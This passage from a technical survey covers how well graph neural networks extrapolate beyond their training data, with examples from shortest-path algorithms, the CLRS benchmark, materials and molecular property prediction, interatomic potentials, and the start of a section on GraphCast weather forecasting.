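Xu and colleagues call this match between network and algorithm linear algorithmic alignment. They hypothesise that a network extrapolates if its design or its input features already contain the non-linear steps, leaving only linear ones to learn. They proved this for a simple case, finding the largest degree in a graph. A network that sums over nodes does not extrapolate, but one that takes a maximum in the readout does, if the training graphs vary enough in their largest and smallest degrees. Training only on cycles fails because every node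 in a cycle has two neighbours.

In experiments on shortest paths, minimum aggregation extrapolated better than sum aggregation, although errors rose when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense. The theorem on linear functions does not cover this case because distances are never negative, so the training examples cannot surround the origin.

The non-linear step can also go into the input. In a test on bodies moving under gravity, GNNs did badly on masses and distances unlike those in training until the researchers gave each edge a feature proportional to the gravitational pull along it. The network then only had to add up the pulls. This worked well, but it requires knowing the law of gravity in advance.

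### A guarantee for shortest paths

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, turned the idea into a guarantee. They begin with about the smallest network that can carry out one Bellman–Ford step:

h_v = σ(w₂ × min σ(W₁₁d_u + W₁₂w_uv + b₁) + b₂),

where σ is ReLU and the minimum runs over the neighbours u. The five learned numbers are W₁₁, W₁₂, w₂, b₁ and b₂. Many settings give the exact algorithm. For example, W₁₁ and W₁₂ can both be 2 if w₂ is 0.5 and the other two are 0.

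The training set has eight paths. Four consist of a single edge of length a, with a different a each time, and the correct distance at the far end is a. The other four have two edges, of lengths a and 0, and start with the middle node already at distance a, which the end node should copy. When both ReLUs are active, fitting the end nodes requires

- w₂W₁₂a + (w₂b₁ + b₂) = a for the single edges;
- w₂W₁₁a + (w₂b₁ + b₂) = a for the pairs of edges.

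Each equation must hold for several values of a, so w₂W₁₁ and w₂W₁₂ must both be 1 and w₂b₁ + b₂ must be 0, which gives exactly the Bellman–Ford step. Using four paths of each kind also rules out solutions in which a ReLU is inactive on some paths.

A nearly perfect fit to the eight paths is enough to bound the error elsewhere. If the error is below ε/20 at every node of these paths, the output on any graph lies between (1 − ε)d − ε and (1 + ε)d + ε, where d is the correct result of the step. For example, if the training errors are below 0.005, ε is 0.1, and a node whose correct distance is 50 gets an output between 44.9 and 55.1.

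A full-sized network has far more parameters and could fit a few small graphs in countless ways. The main theorem therefore uses a loss that penalises complexity:

mean absolute error + η × (number of non-zero parameters).

Let the network have L message-passing layers, with m layers in each of its learned functions, and let the task be K steps of Bellman–Ford. The proof has four steps:

1. A network can carry out the K steps exactly with mL + mK + K non-zero parameters, which is 10 when all three numbers are 2.
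2. No network with fewer can fit certain graphs in the training set, so the lowest possible loss is η times that number.
3. Each extra parameter costs η. A network whose loss is within ε of the minimum, with ε smaller than η, therefore has no spare parameters. Each of its K steps reduces to μ × min(h_u + νw_uv), with one number h_u per node.
4. The training set also contains paths of K + 1 edges, with lengths that cause large errors unless μ and ν are close to the right values.

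The network's output on any permitted graph is then within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct K-step distance, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. The theorem also requires η to be below 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)), so with 10 parameters the guaranteed error is always under 5 per cent.

### What the guarantee needs

The theorem applies only if several conditions hold:

- The network aggregates by taking minima, and its input marks the source.
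- Edge lengths are not negative, and the number that stands for "not yet reached" is larger than their sum.
- The training set includes the chosen graphs. Adding others is allowed but increases M, which weakens the guarantee.
- Training brings the loss to within ε of its lowest possible value.

The last condition is the hardest to ensure. A count of nonzero parameters has no useful gradient, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead. There is no proof that gradient descent will then get close enough to the minimum. But their theoretical proof gives the minimum's exact value, so anyone can check a trained network against it, and the network trained with the penalty passed this check.

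The network trained with the penalty had two layers and learned two Bellman–Ford steps. On 200 test graphs, including complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, its error was 0.006, compared with 0.288 for one trained without it. The researchers then tested both networks on random graphs with about five neighbours per node. Running a network three times in a row covers six steps.

| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty (% error) | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
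|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 6.17 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 2.42 | 0.36 | 8.81 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.83 | 0.35 | 9.51 | 0.41 |

Over two steps, the number of nodes made little difference even without the penalty. This is as expected, because a two-layer network uses only the surroundings within two links of each node, and those look much the same in all three sizes of graph. Repeating the steps was the harder test. The guarantee allows errors to multiply, so a 5 per cent error in each run could make a distance 2.7 times its true length after 20 runs. A large graph with short routes is therefore an easier test than a small one with long routes.

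### Which other algorithms a network can learn

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach beyond Bellman–Ford. Like the stability bounds described earlier, its proof relies on a limit to how steep a function can be. Suppose that the outputs of the network and the algorithm each change by at most twice the distance the input moves, that every possible input lies within 0.01 of a training example, and that the error on each example is at most 0.01. Between any input and its nearest example, each output can change by at most 0.02, so the error is at most 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 everywhere.

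A finite training set can come close to graphs of every size if the features stay within fixed limits and the network combines neighbours with a mean, minimum or maximum. K layers reach only K links, and these functions do not grow with the number of neighbours, so a small neighbourhood can closely match a huge one. The argument fails for plain sums because a sum can encode the number of neighbours, which has no upper limit, and no finite set of examples comes close to every possible number.

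The theorem covers Bellman–Ford, problems that reduce to it, and a shortened form of PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links. Stopping PageRank after K steps causes an error of at most ξ^K for a graph of any size, where ξ is a fixed damping factor. With ξ = 0.85, 29 steps bring the error below 0.01.

In general, the theorem shows only that a suitable training set exists. For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues construct one from just K + 1 paths and use a penalty that works with gradient descent. If the loss is within ε < 1/2 of its minimum, the error at distance d is at most ε(d + 1). The guarantee requires a network with exactly K layers, and both the penalty strength and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with K.

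The networks in these experiments learned two or three Bellman–Ford steps, again a very small number. On random graphs with a constant average degree, the test error was 0.0035 with 64 nodes and 0.0030 with 1,024. A standard network without a marked source had errors of 0.97 and 0.99, because its input did not show where the routes began.

Random node features let a GNN tell apart nodes that otherwise look identical, and for any one graph size such networks can approximate every function of a graph. In *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) proved that some functions are beyond any single network that has to handle all sizes. If there is a fixed limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input, nearly equal random features have nearly the same effect. The features then work like a fixed set of colours, which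 is too small to tell apart all the nodes of a very large graph. Size generalisation requires the same network to work on larger graphs, so proving that a suitable network exists for each size separately does not show it.

### The CLRS benchmark

CLRS-30, named after a standard textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, tests a much wider range of algorithms. Its thirty algorithms cover tasks such as sorting, string matching and searching graphs. Models train on inputs of up to 16 items, and the test inputs have 64. The training data can include hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate states.

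Average scores have risen from 80.0 per cent in 2022 to over 97 per cent. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) reached 88.4 per cent with its M-ReNAR model. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached 96.6 per cent with a network that stores a vector for every pair of nodes instead of every node. It updates the vector for the pair (i, k) by combining those for (i, j) and (j, k) for every j, following the pattern of the Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm. This takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes.

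When FloydNet was trained with the same settings but on a fixed set of examples instead of an unlimited supply of new ones, its average score fell to 90.1 per cent, and its score on one string-matching algorithm fell from 99 to 27 per cent. Hints raised its score on depth-first search from 75 to 100 per cent but lowered it on binary search from 94 to 25.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, averaged 97.0 per cent without hints by training one network per algorithm, and 97.2 per cent with a single network for all thirty. The design addresses the tendency of attention to become less focused as inputs grow. If the right candidate has a score of 5 and every other candidate has 0, the right one gets 91 per cent of the attention when there are 15 others, but only 13 per cent when there are 1,000. Half of the network therefore counts the candidates that pass learned tests and compares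 the counts, which remains precise as candidates are added. Choosing the best-suited version of the network for each algorithm raised the average to 98.0 per cent, but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. When the choices were registered beforehand, the average was 94.8 per cent.

These scores are weaker evidence of extrapolation than they look, because the official Bellman–Ford test contains only routes of 4 to 7 edges. When Mohsenvand tested a version trained on eleven of the hardest tasks, its Bellman–Ford score fell to 77.3 per cent on 256-node graphs with much longer routes. On a map of 250 towns with routes of up to 63 roads, three Bellman–Ford networks correctly identified the previous town on the shortest route for 58, 27 and 137 of the towns. Another version got all 250 right. It rebuilds its state from yes-or-no comparisons at every step, so small errors cannot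 build up, but the step that adds route lengths is also built in.

Other researchers have restricted the network's state in a similar way. According to *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), networks that limit each node to a fixed list of states achieve perfect scores on several graph algorithms outside the training distribution. However, they learn those states from hints. Mohsenvand notes that without hints, one such network labelled only 79 per cent of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

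### Fitting every step and still failing

In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) found that a network can reproduce every intermediate step of breadth-first search without having learned the algorithm. Breadth-first search spreads out from a source one link at a time, and the hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far. They drew 6,000 training graphs, each with at most 16 nodes, from the training distribution of SALSA-CLRS, a version of the CLRS benchmark with larger and sparser test graphs.

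Their network carries a hidden state from step to step and takes each node's degree as an input. They trained it from 23 random starting points and tested it on chains of up to 64 clusters, each with 16 fully connected nodes. The search needs 77 steps on average in the longest chains. Seventeen of the trained networks made no mistakes. The other six had reproduced every hint on every training graph, but after a number of correct steps they marked nodes as reached too early, an error the researchers call a premature flood. On one graph of 1,024 nodes, a network made no mistakes until step 16, but by step 17 it had marked every node as reached.

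High node degrees triggered the floods. Nodes in the clusters have at least 15 links, while 99 per cent of nodes in the training graphs had 11 or fewer. The same six networks correctly searched mazes more than 400 links deep, where nodes have about two links each, but all six flooded when the researchers set the degree input to about 15 at every node. Fixing the input at a typical value repaired all six networks. Training without the degree input, or adding 200 dense graphs to the training set, also prevented the failure.

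The hints could not rule out this behaviour because 99 per cent of the training graphs were at most five links deep. After step five, only 156 of the 61,200 training nodes were still unreached, so nearly all the later hints marked the whole graph as reached. A state that drifts towards "reached" fits these hints as well as a real search does. The shortest-path guarantee avoids this ambiguity because it relies on training graphs that expose wrong solutions and on a penalty for every unnecessary parameter.

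Even without the degree input, the network failed in 15 of 23 runs when it summed over neighbours instead of averaging. Some of the benchmark's own models also flooded, although they never use the degree as an input. Among the runs that had fitted small graphs well, three of seven GINs and one of ten pointer graph networks flooded on the longest chains. They began flooding at nearly the same step on mazes as on clusters, so high degrees cannot have been the trigger. One of the GINs also flooded on the benchmark's test graphs of 1,600 nodes, from about step 18. The study covers only one algorithm, but its advice applies more widely. It recommends checking whether any input or sum leaves its training range and testing on graphs that are both deep and dense.

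### Larger graphs without long routes

Many practical tasks do not need information from distant nodes, and these may be no harder on larger graphs. Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025), in *GraphUniverse*, tested this with a generator that produces families of graphs. Each node belongs to a community, and each community keeps its typical features and links from one graph to the next. The researchers trained models on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes, then tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 and 550 to 700 nodes.

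When the task was to identify each node's community, performance fell by only about 2 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the task being local, since most of the information a model needs is in a node's neighbours. The result is consistent with the shortest-path tests, where a tenfold increase in nodes had little effect over two steps.

The results were different for counting triangles in a graph, which only three models did well at the original sizes: GIN, GPS (which adds attention between all nodes) and Neural Sheaf Diffusion (which learns a separate transformation for each edge). On larger graphs, GIN failed, but GPS remained accurate, as did Neural Sheaf Diffusion until it ran out of memory on the largest ones.

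GIN may never have learned to count triangles. If all nodes have the same features, message passing cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes, because every node has two neighbours in both. The features in GraphUniverse vary, so the task is not impossible there, but GIN could instead have estimated the count from the number of nodes and links. Such an estimate can go wrong on larger graphs. In a purely random graph with an average of 10 links per node, the expected number of triangles is about 10³/6, or 167, whatever the number of nodes. A model that had learned to add a small amount for every node would predict too many triangles.

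Van Langendonck and colleagues conclude that traditional message-passing networks overfit to the graph sizes they train on when they predict a property of the whole graph. The evidence for this comes largely from GIN, because the other traditional networks did not solve the task on small graphs either.

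## Predicting molecules and materials unlike the training data

Chemists use GNNs to search for molecules and crystals that nobody has made. The best candidates may contain unfamiliar elements or structures, or have property values beyond any in the training data. Most of the correct answers in the tests below come from density functional theory (DFT), a standard way to calculate a material's energy and other properties from quantum mechanics. A GNN can predict the same quantities much faster.

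### From atoms to a graph

In the simplest graph of a molecule, the node features identify each atom's element and the edge features give the type of each bond. This graph leaves out the molecule's shape, so many models also use the distances between atoms, which stay the same when the molecule rotates. Some add the angles between bonds.

A crystal repeats the same small block of atoms in every direction. Models usually represent one block as a graph, linking each atom to others within a fixed distance, often about 5 ångströms (Å), including atoms in neighbouring blocks. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and most bonds are 1 to 3 Å long.

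### Near-duplicates in a random split

Materials datasets often contain many variations on one structure. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) used 9,024 layered crystals, made by inserting each of 48 elements into each of 188 host structures. They predicted formation energy, the energy change when a crystal forms from its pure elements, in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

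A random split put 80 per cent of these crystals in the training data, so for a typical test crystal, the model could train on about 38 of the other 47 crystals with the same host. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight, was 0.055 eV per atom. When the researchers held out entire hosts from training, the same method's RMSE rose to 0.099 eV per atom.

Even the list of hosts contained near-duplicates. Graphite appeared more than once, with its layers stacked in different orders, so holding out one version would have left another in the training data. Sugiura and Mizoguchi avoided this by sorting the 188 hosts into 139 groups by composition.

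### A leakage audit in drug discovery

PDBbind is a collection of structures of proteins bound to small molecules, called ligands. Researchers use it to train models that predict how strongly a ligand binds. The 2020 release has 19,443 structures. According to *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes* (2024), many proteins appear with only one ligand and a few with more than 100, and the usual splits leak information from the test set into the training set. If a test protein and its ligand closely resemble a training pair, a model can repeat the known binding strength without learning how the two fit together.

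*Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) reorganised the data to keep similar proteins and ligands on the same side of the split. Its authors also removed ligands with chemical bonds to their proteins, structures with overlapping atoms and ligands containing very rare elements, and made the units consistent. They then made three comparisons:

1. Existing models, trained on the old split, did well on the new test set because of leakage.
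2. The same models, retrained on the new training set, gave a truer measure of performance. *HonestAffinity* (2026) puts the reported falls at 0.10 to 0.20 in Pearson correlation for several published models.
3. On BDB2020+, a separate collection of binding data, the retrained models generally did better than the originals.

A fall of that size is substantial. If a model's correlation drops from 0.80 to 0.65, for example, its predictions account for 42 per cent of the variation instead of 64 per cent.

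The third result is more surprising, because changing the split adds no information. Removing near-duplicates may have stopped the models from relying on memory, but the cleaner data could also explain the improvement. Independent test sets also need checking for similarity to the training data. Another such set was prepared from the main protease of the virus that causes COVID-19, but PDBbind already contained similar proteins from the original SARS virus.

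### Five ways to hold data out

Stricter splits remove a whole category of material from the training data, but each leaves something useful behind.

| Split by | What the test set contains | What may remain in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Element | Every material containing, say, bromine | Compounds of similar elements, such as chlorine |
| Structure | One crystal type or a cluster of similar crystals | The same elements in slightly different arrangements |
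| Scaffold | Molecules with unfamiliar cores | The same side groups and similar cores |
| Date | Materials added after a certain date | Earlier versions of the same materials |
| Property value | The highest and lowest values | Similar materials with ordinary values |

Suppose a property of a chain molecule equals 10 units per carbon atom, and the training set contains chains of one to ten carbons ending in chlorine or iodine. A model that copies the value from the training chain closest in length predicts bromine chains of the same lengths perfectly, so it passes a test on a held-out element. But it predicts 100 instead of 150 for a chain of 15 carbons, so it fails a test on values above the training range. A model that has learned the rule of 10 units per carbon passes both tests.

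Suppose chains ending in fluorine have a value of only 7 units per carbon. Both models would predict 100 for a ten-carbon chain, but the true value is 70. Accuracy on bromine would have been a poor predictor of accuracy on fluorine, even though each test holds out one element.

### Held-out elements

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in over 700 tests on three databases of crystals, reported in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. Each test held out every crystal that contained a particular element, contained any element from a particular row or column of the periodic table, or had a particular type of symmetry. The models ranged from decision trees to ALIGNN, a GNN that uses bond angles.

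Most of the tests were easy. On one database, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85 per cent of held-out elements, and XGBoost, a much simpler model built from decision trees, reached that level for 68 per cent. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the test set's average. Tests that held out a type of symmetry were easier still, because a slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry while leaving its atoms in nearly the same places.

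Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, though it still ranked them fairly well.

To find out why the tests differed so much, Li and colleagues mapped a trained model's vector for each crystal onto two dimensions and measured how densely the training crystals surrounded each test crystal. When they held out magnesium, 76 per cent of its compounds lay in regions that the training data covered well, but when they held out oxygen, 87 per cent of its compounds lay outside such regions, and the R² for those compounds was close to zero.

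Earlier work reported that large models trained on simpler crystals could make accurate predictions for crystals with five or more elements, and described this as an emergent ability. By a measure based on the density of training crystals, 92 per cent of those test crystals were inside the training region, so the models were mostly interpolating. The measure is approximate, because it depends on a chosen density threshold and a model might wrongly place an unfamiliar crystal among familiar ones. Even so, errors tended to be higher where training crystals were sparse.

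More training data did not solve the hard cases. On the largest database, ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million crystals, none of which contained hydrogen. As the model learned more about other elements, its bias on hydrogen compounds grew.

The way a model encodes each element also matters. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, held out six elements in turn and changed only the node features. One-hot encoding gives every element its own input, set to 1 for that element and 0 for all others. If an element is missing from the training data, its input is always 0 during training, so the weights on that input are never fitted and the network's response to the element is close to arbitrary.

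When oxygen was held out of training, the mean absolute error was 2.83 eV per atom with one-hot encoding and 0.75 with features that group elements by shared chemical attributes. Giving every element the same features, which hides all chemical differences, produced an error of 0.92. For fluorine, the grouped features did slightly worse than identical features, with an error of 1.20 against 1.05. Grouping elements by chemical attributes can therefore increase the error if the missing element behaves differently from those with similar attributes.

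Adding ten crystals that contained the missing element to the training data brought the error below 0.2 eV per atom for all six elements. Li and colleagues had suggested that simple linear corrections could address the systematic biases, but the corrections were not enough here. In a separate run on hydrogen, a linear correction fitted to ten crystals reduced the error from 1.62 to 0.59 eV per atom, while retraining with the same ten reduced it to 0.14 eV per atom.

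### MatUQ and its 1,375 tasks

*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MatUQ, a benchmark that tests 12 GNNs on six datasets. The properties range from refractive index to the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. Some splits hold out clusters of similar crystals, and others hold out crystals with unusual structures or property values.

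A thousand of the 1,375 tasks come from splits that seem to test a model on one isolated crystal at a time, or on one crystal and its ten nearest neighbours, so the tasks are less varied than one might expect from their number. The main results compare strict splits only with one another, so they do not show how much accuracy a model loses compared with a random split.

A new split called SOAP-LOCO, which clusters crystals by the arrangement of atoms around each atom, produced the highest average error on five of the six datasets. On the superconductors, the average error was 76, compared with 14 for an older clustering method. The new split is hard partly because, on most datasets, the researchers chose the number of SOAP-LOCO clusters that maximised the error, while the older method almost always used 50. The superconductors were divided into only ten clusters, so each test also removed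 more of the training data.

On the hardest split of each dataset, ALIGNN had the lowest error for three datasets, CrystalFramer (2025) for two and SODNet (2024) for one. SchNet (2018) had the second-lowest error for three.

SchNet and DimeNet++ also had average errors in the tens of millions when predicting superconducting temperatures. These errors come from 50 predictions per crystal, each made with random parts of the network switched off (dropout). Without dropout, the error averaged only 76 across all 12 models, so dropout probably caused most of the two models' error.

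The benchmark's largest positive claim is that training models to estimate their own uncertainty cut errors by 70.6 per cent. For six of the seven models compared, the figures for standard training came from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may explain some of the reduction. The percentage also comes from averaging errors measured in three different units.

The uncertainty estimates were only moderately useful, and a chemist could not rely on them to identify the failures. The best estimate for each dataset had a rank correlation with the actual errors of between 0.15 and 0.61, where 1 would mean that it ordered the predictions perfectly by accuracy.

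### Property values in the tail

In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on molecules with extreme properties. Eight of the ten properties came from QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small organic molecules. For each property, the researchers estimated how common each value was and held out the 10 per cent of molecules with the rarest values, which were mostly the highest and lowest. A random 10 per cent of the molecules served as the ordinary test set.

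The table gives the RMSE on ordinary values and then on tail values, in each property's units. The gap is the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals, and the dipole moment measures how unevenly its charge is spread.

| Model | Heat capacity | Orbital energy gap | Dipole moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (no graph) | 0.375 → 3.362 | 0.0085 → 0.0371 | 0.674 → 2.899 |
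| ModernBERT (molecules as text) | 0.407 → 0.611 | 0.0095 → 0.0324 | 0.698 → 2.657 |
| Chemprop (GNN, bonds only) | 0.340 → 2.118 | 0.0058 → 0.0269 | 0.545 → 2.304 |
| TGNN (GNN, bonds only) | 0.377 → 0.627 | 0.0178 → 0.0424 | 0.673 → 2.524 |
| MACE (GNN with distances) | 0.134 → 0.229 | 0.0181 → 0.0409 | 0.430 → 2.228 |
| GotenNet (GNN with distances) | 0.197 → 0.302 | 0.0088 → 0.0229 | 0.319 → 2.173 |

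GotenNet did best in the tail on seven of the ten properties, but its tail error averaged about three times its ordinary error. The ratio was 1.5 for heat capacity and 6.8 for dipole moment. Heat capacity is roughly proportional to the number of atoms, so a model that adds up a contribution from each atom can extrapolate beyond the training range. Dipole moment and the orbital gap depend on how electrons are distributed over the molecule. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that models fail on such properties because their inputs do not describe the electrons explicitly.

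Chemprop and TGNN had similar errors on ordinary heat capacities, but Chemprop's error on extreme values was more than three times TGNN's. Neither model uses distances between atoms, so other design choices must also affect accuracy on extremes.

Plots of predicted against true values often had an S shape, because the models predicted values for the tail molecules that were near the ends of the training range but seldom far enough beyond it. These predictions can still help a chemist pick candidates, although they understate how extreme the best ones are.

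The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of split, because R² can hide large errors on extreme values. It compares a model's squared error with the spread of the true values, which is large when a test set contains both very high and very low values. For the layered crystals, Sugiura and Mizoguchi reported an RMSE of 0.205 eV per atom on extreme energies and 0.099 on unfamiliar hosts, yet R² was slightly higher on the extreme energies, at 0.975 against 0.969. Antoniuk and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating R² separately for each tail and averaging the two. On that measure, GotenNet scored 0.99 for heat capacity but only 0.11 for dipole moment.

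The ratio of tail error to ordinary error can also mislead. When predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat rather than water, a language model called Regression Transformer had an ordinary error of 1.14 and a tail error of 1.16. Because these are nearly equal, the model looks robust, but both of Chemprop's errors were lower, at 0.46 and 1.05.

Pretraining on huge collections of molecules cut three language models' errors on ordinary molecules by 12 to 35 per cent on average, but barely changed their errors on molecules in the tail. Adding a few tail molecules to the training data reduced Chemprop's tail errors on seven of eight properties, all except dipole moment. This requires finding some tail molecules first, which is often the purpose of the search.

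### A method that predicts beyond the training range

Sugiura and Mizoguchi argue that GNNs fail on extreme values because training adjusts the whole network to the range of values it sees. They instead run each crystal through three fixed GNNs, which other researchers had pretrained on molecules sticking to surfaces, then join the resulting vectors and train only a simple regression model on them. They compared this method with fully fine-tuning one of the three GNNs, CGCNN.

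Both models were trained on layered crystals with formation energies between −1.7 and 0.1 eV per atom, then tested on crystals with energies outside that range. The RMSE was 0.205 for the new method and 0.378 for CGCNN.

In a test that split the data by date, models trained on alloys from a 2018 database predicted the energies of alloys added by 2021. Energies went up to 1.575 eV per atom in the training set and 4.416 eV per atom in the test set.

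| Method | RMSE within the training range | RMSE above it |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed GNNs with simple regression | 0.151 | 0.881 |
| Hand-designed features with the same regression | 0.240 | 2.262 |
| Fine-tuned CGCNN | 0.332 | 2.778 |

Above the training range, the error fell from 2.778 with CGCNN to 0.881 with the new method, but CGCNN was a weak baseline. A model that always predicted 1.575 would be at most 2.84 too low, and only 1.42 too low for an alloy in the middle of the tail. CGCNN did worse than this constant prediction unless most of the tail alloys were near the top. Its error was also more than twice the new method's inside the training range, where no extrapolation was needed.

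The overall RMSEs imply that only about 9 per cent of the test alloys were above the training range. A fairer comparison uses the whole test set, on which the new method still did clearly better, with an RMSE of 0.296 compared with 0.537 for the best earlier method, which was based on decision trees.

The explanation is less convincing than the result. Fully trained networks can go beyond their training range, as GotenNet did for heat capacity and as ReLU networks do in straight lines. The regression model is also not a straight line in the GNN features. It predicts

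b + Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where x is the new crystal's feature vector, the xᵢ are those of training crystals, and b, the αᵢ and γ are constants. Far from every training crystal, the exponentials vanish and the prediction returns to b. The method can therefore predict an extreme energy only when the crystal's features are still fairly close to familiar ones. Sugiura and Mizoguchi acknowledge this limit on distance.

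The failures are consistent with that explanation. Among unfamiliar hosts, errors were larger for compounds based on yttrium oxide or graphite. Few crystals in the dataset contained yttrium. Carbon was common, but graphite was the only electrically neutral host, and its electrons were spread across its layers, unlike those in the other hosts. The method predicted lithium compounds well even though the pretraining data contained no lithium, because the layered crystals contained plenty of it.

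### How large a structure a model can generate

Generative models output atomic positions instead of predicting a property. *How Far Can You Grow?* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five such models could build nanoparticles larger or smaller than those in training. Each correct answer was a sphere cut from one of ten known crystals. The training particles had radii from 8 to 28 Å. The ordinary tests used six radii within that range, averaging 16 Å, and the extrapolation tests used 6, 7, 29 and 30 Å.

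For three models, the typical distance between generated and correct atom positions was 12 to 13 per cent greater in the extrapolation tests. The larger radii in those tests can explain all of this increase, though Polat and colleagues treat it as a loss of quality outside the training range. They found that these models' errors grew in proportion to the radius. The extrapolation radii average 18 Å, 12.5 per cent more than the 16 Å baseline, so the errors would rise by 12.5 per cent even if being outside the training range had no effect.

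The errors were also large at every size. Placing every atom of a solid sphere at its centre would give an error of √(3/5) (about 0.77) times the radius, or about 12.4 Å on average in the ordinary tests. FlowMM barely improved on this, with an error of 11.55 Å. ADiT had the lowest error, 7.15 Å, but its error in the distances between neighbouring atoms exceeded 0.6 Å at every size tested, which is a large fraction of a bond length.

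The other two models, DiffCSP and MatterGen, placed atoms thousands of ångströms away. The researchers had shrunk all five models to about 500,000 parameters to make the comparison even. At its published size of 47 million parameters, MatterGen was stable, with errors of 17.6 Å in the ordinary tests and 19.8 Å in the extrapolation tests, again a rise of about 12 per cent.

The experiment does not show how large a particle the models can build accurately, because none of them built accurate particles even within the training range. It also tested only a modest increase in size. The largest particle had 24 per cent more atoms than the largest in training, but its radius was only 7 per cent greater.

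### Interatomic potentials under strain and pressure

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of any arrangement of atoms. The slope of the energy gives the force on each atom, so a computer can simulate how the atoms move. Several GNNs now serve as universal potentials, which cover most of the periodic table. Their training data comes mainly from DFT calculations in which atoms settle into a stable arrangement, so it contains few high-energy arrangements.

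*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of these potentials (M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0) tend to underestimate energies and forces away from equilibrium. A spring with stiffness *k* stores an energy of ½*kx*² when stretched by *x* and pulls back with a force of *kx*. If a model underestimates *k* by 20 per cent, the energy and force are also 20 per cent too low, and the spring's frequency, which is proportional to √*k*, is about 11 per cent too low.

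The same bias appeared in surfaces, defects and vibrations. More than 90 per cent of 229 materials vibrated too slowly in the models. For 470 paths that magnesium ions can take through crystals, the models mostly underestimated the energy barrier, with average errors of 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet. The hopping rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so at room temperature a barrier 0.3 eV too low makes the predicted rate roughly 100,000 times too high.

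Deng and colleagues then sampled high-energy arrangements of 1,000 compounds and plotted each model's forces against those from DFT. A slope of 1 would mean no softening, and over 90 per cent of the compounds had a slope below 1. Because the bias is consistent, multiplying all of a model's forces by one number can remove much of it. For one lithium compound, they fitted that number to a single high-energy structure, which raised CHGNet's slope from 0.86 to 0.97.

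They describe this as an effective solution, and it did correct the slope, but the average force error fell only from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Across the 1,000 compounds, the best single multiplier removed about 15 per cent of the error. Adjusting all of CHGNet's parameters on ten structures of the lithium compound reduced the error more, to 0.125 eV/Å. But the training and test structures came from simulations of the same compound, so this was closer to a random split with near-duplicates than to a test on new chemistry.

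High pressure causes a similar problem by pushing atoms closer together than in most of the training data. In *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested universal potentials from 0 to 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. Accuracy fell considerably as the pressure rose. They attribute this to the training data rather than the models' design, because fine-tuning on high-pressure structures readily improved the results.

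Fine-tuning still depends on choosing the right examples, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *A Study on the Fine-Tuning Performance of Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials (U-MLIPs)*. They recommend filtering the data or using active learning, which adds new DFT calculations where the model is weak. Choosing examples is harder for a simulation of something nobody has observed, because the researcher may not know in advance which arrangements the atoms will reach.

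## Weather models and record-breaking events

Researchers usually test AI weather models on past events from after the training period, because a new forecast can't be checked until the weather happens, whereas a GNN's prediction in chemistry can be checked with a DFT calculation. Most of these weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physical model. Researchers usually compare them with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which is produced by solving the equations of physics on a supercomputer.

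### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, covers the globe with a grid of 1,038,240 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point carries 227 numbers: five for the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and six, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe a forecast that runs as follows:

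1. The model takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago.
2. One GNN layer passes information from the grid points to nearby nodes of a coarser mesh, which has 40,962 nodes.
3. Sixteen more layers, each with its own weights, pass messages between the mesh nodes.
4. A final layer passes the results back to the grid. Its output is the change over the next six hours, which the model adds to the current state.
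5. The cycle repeats from the predicted state. Forty cycles make a ten-day forecast, in under a minute.

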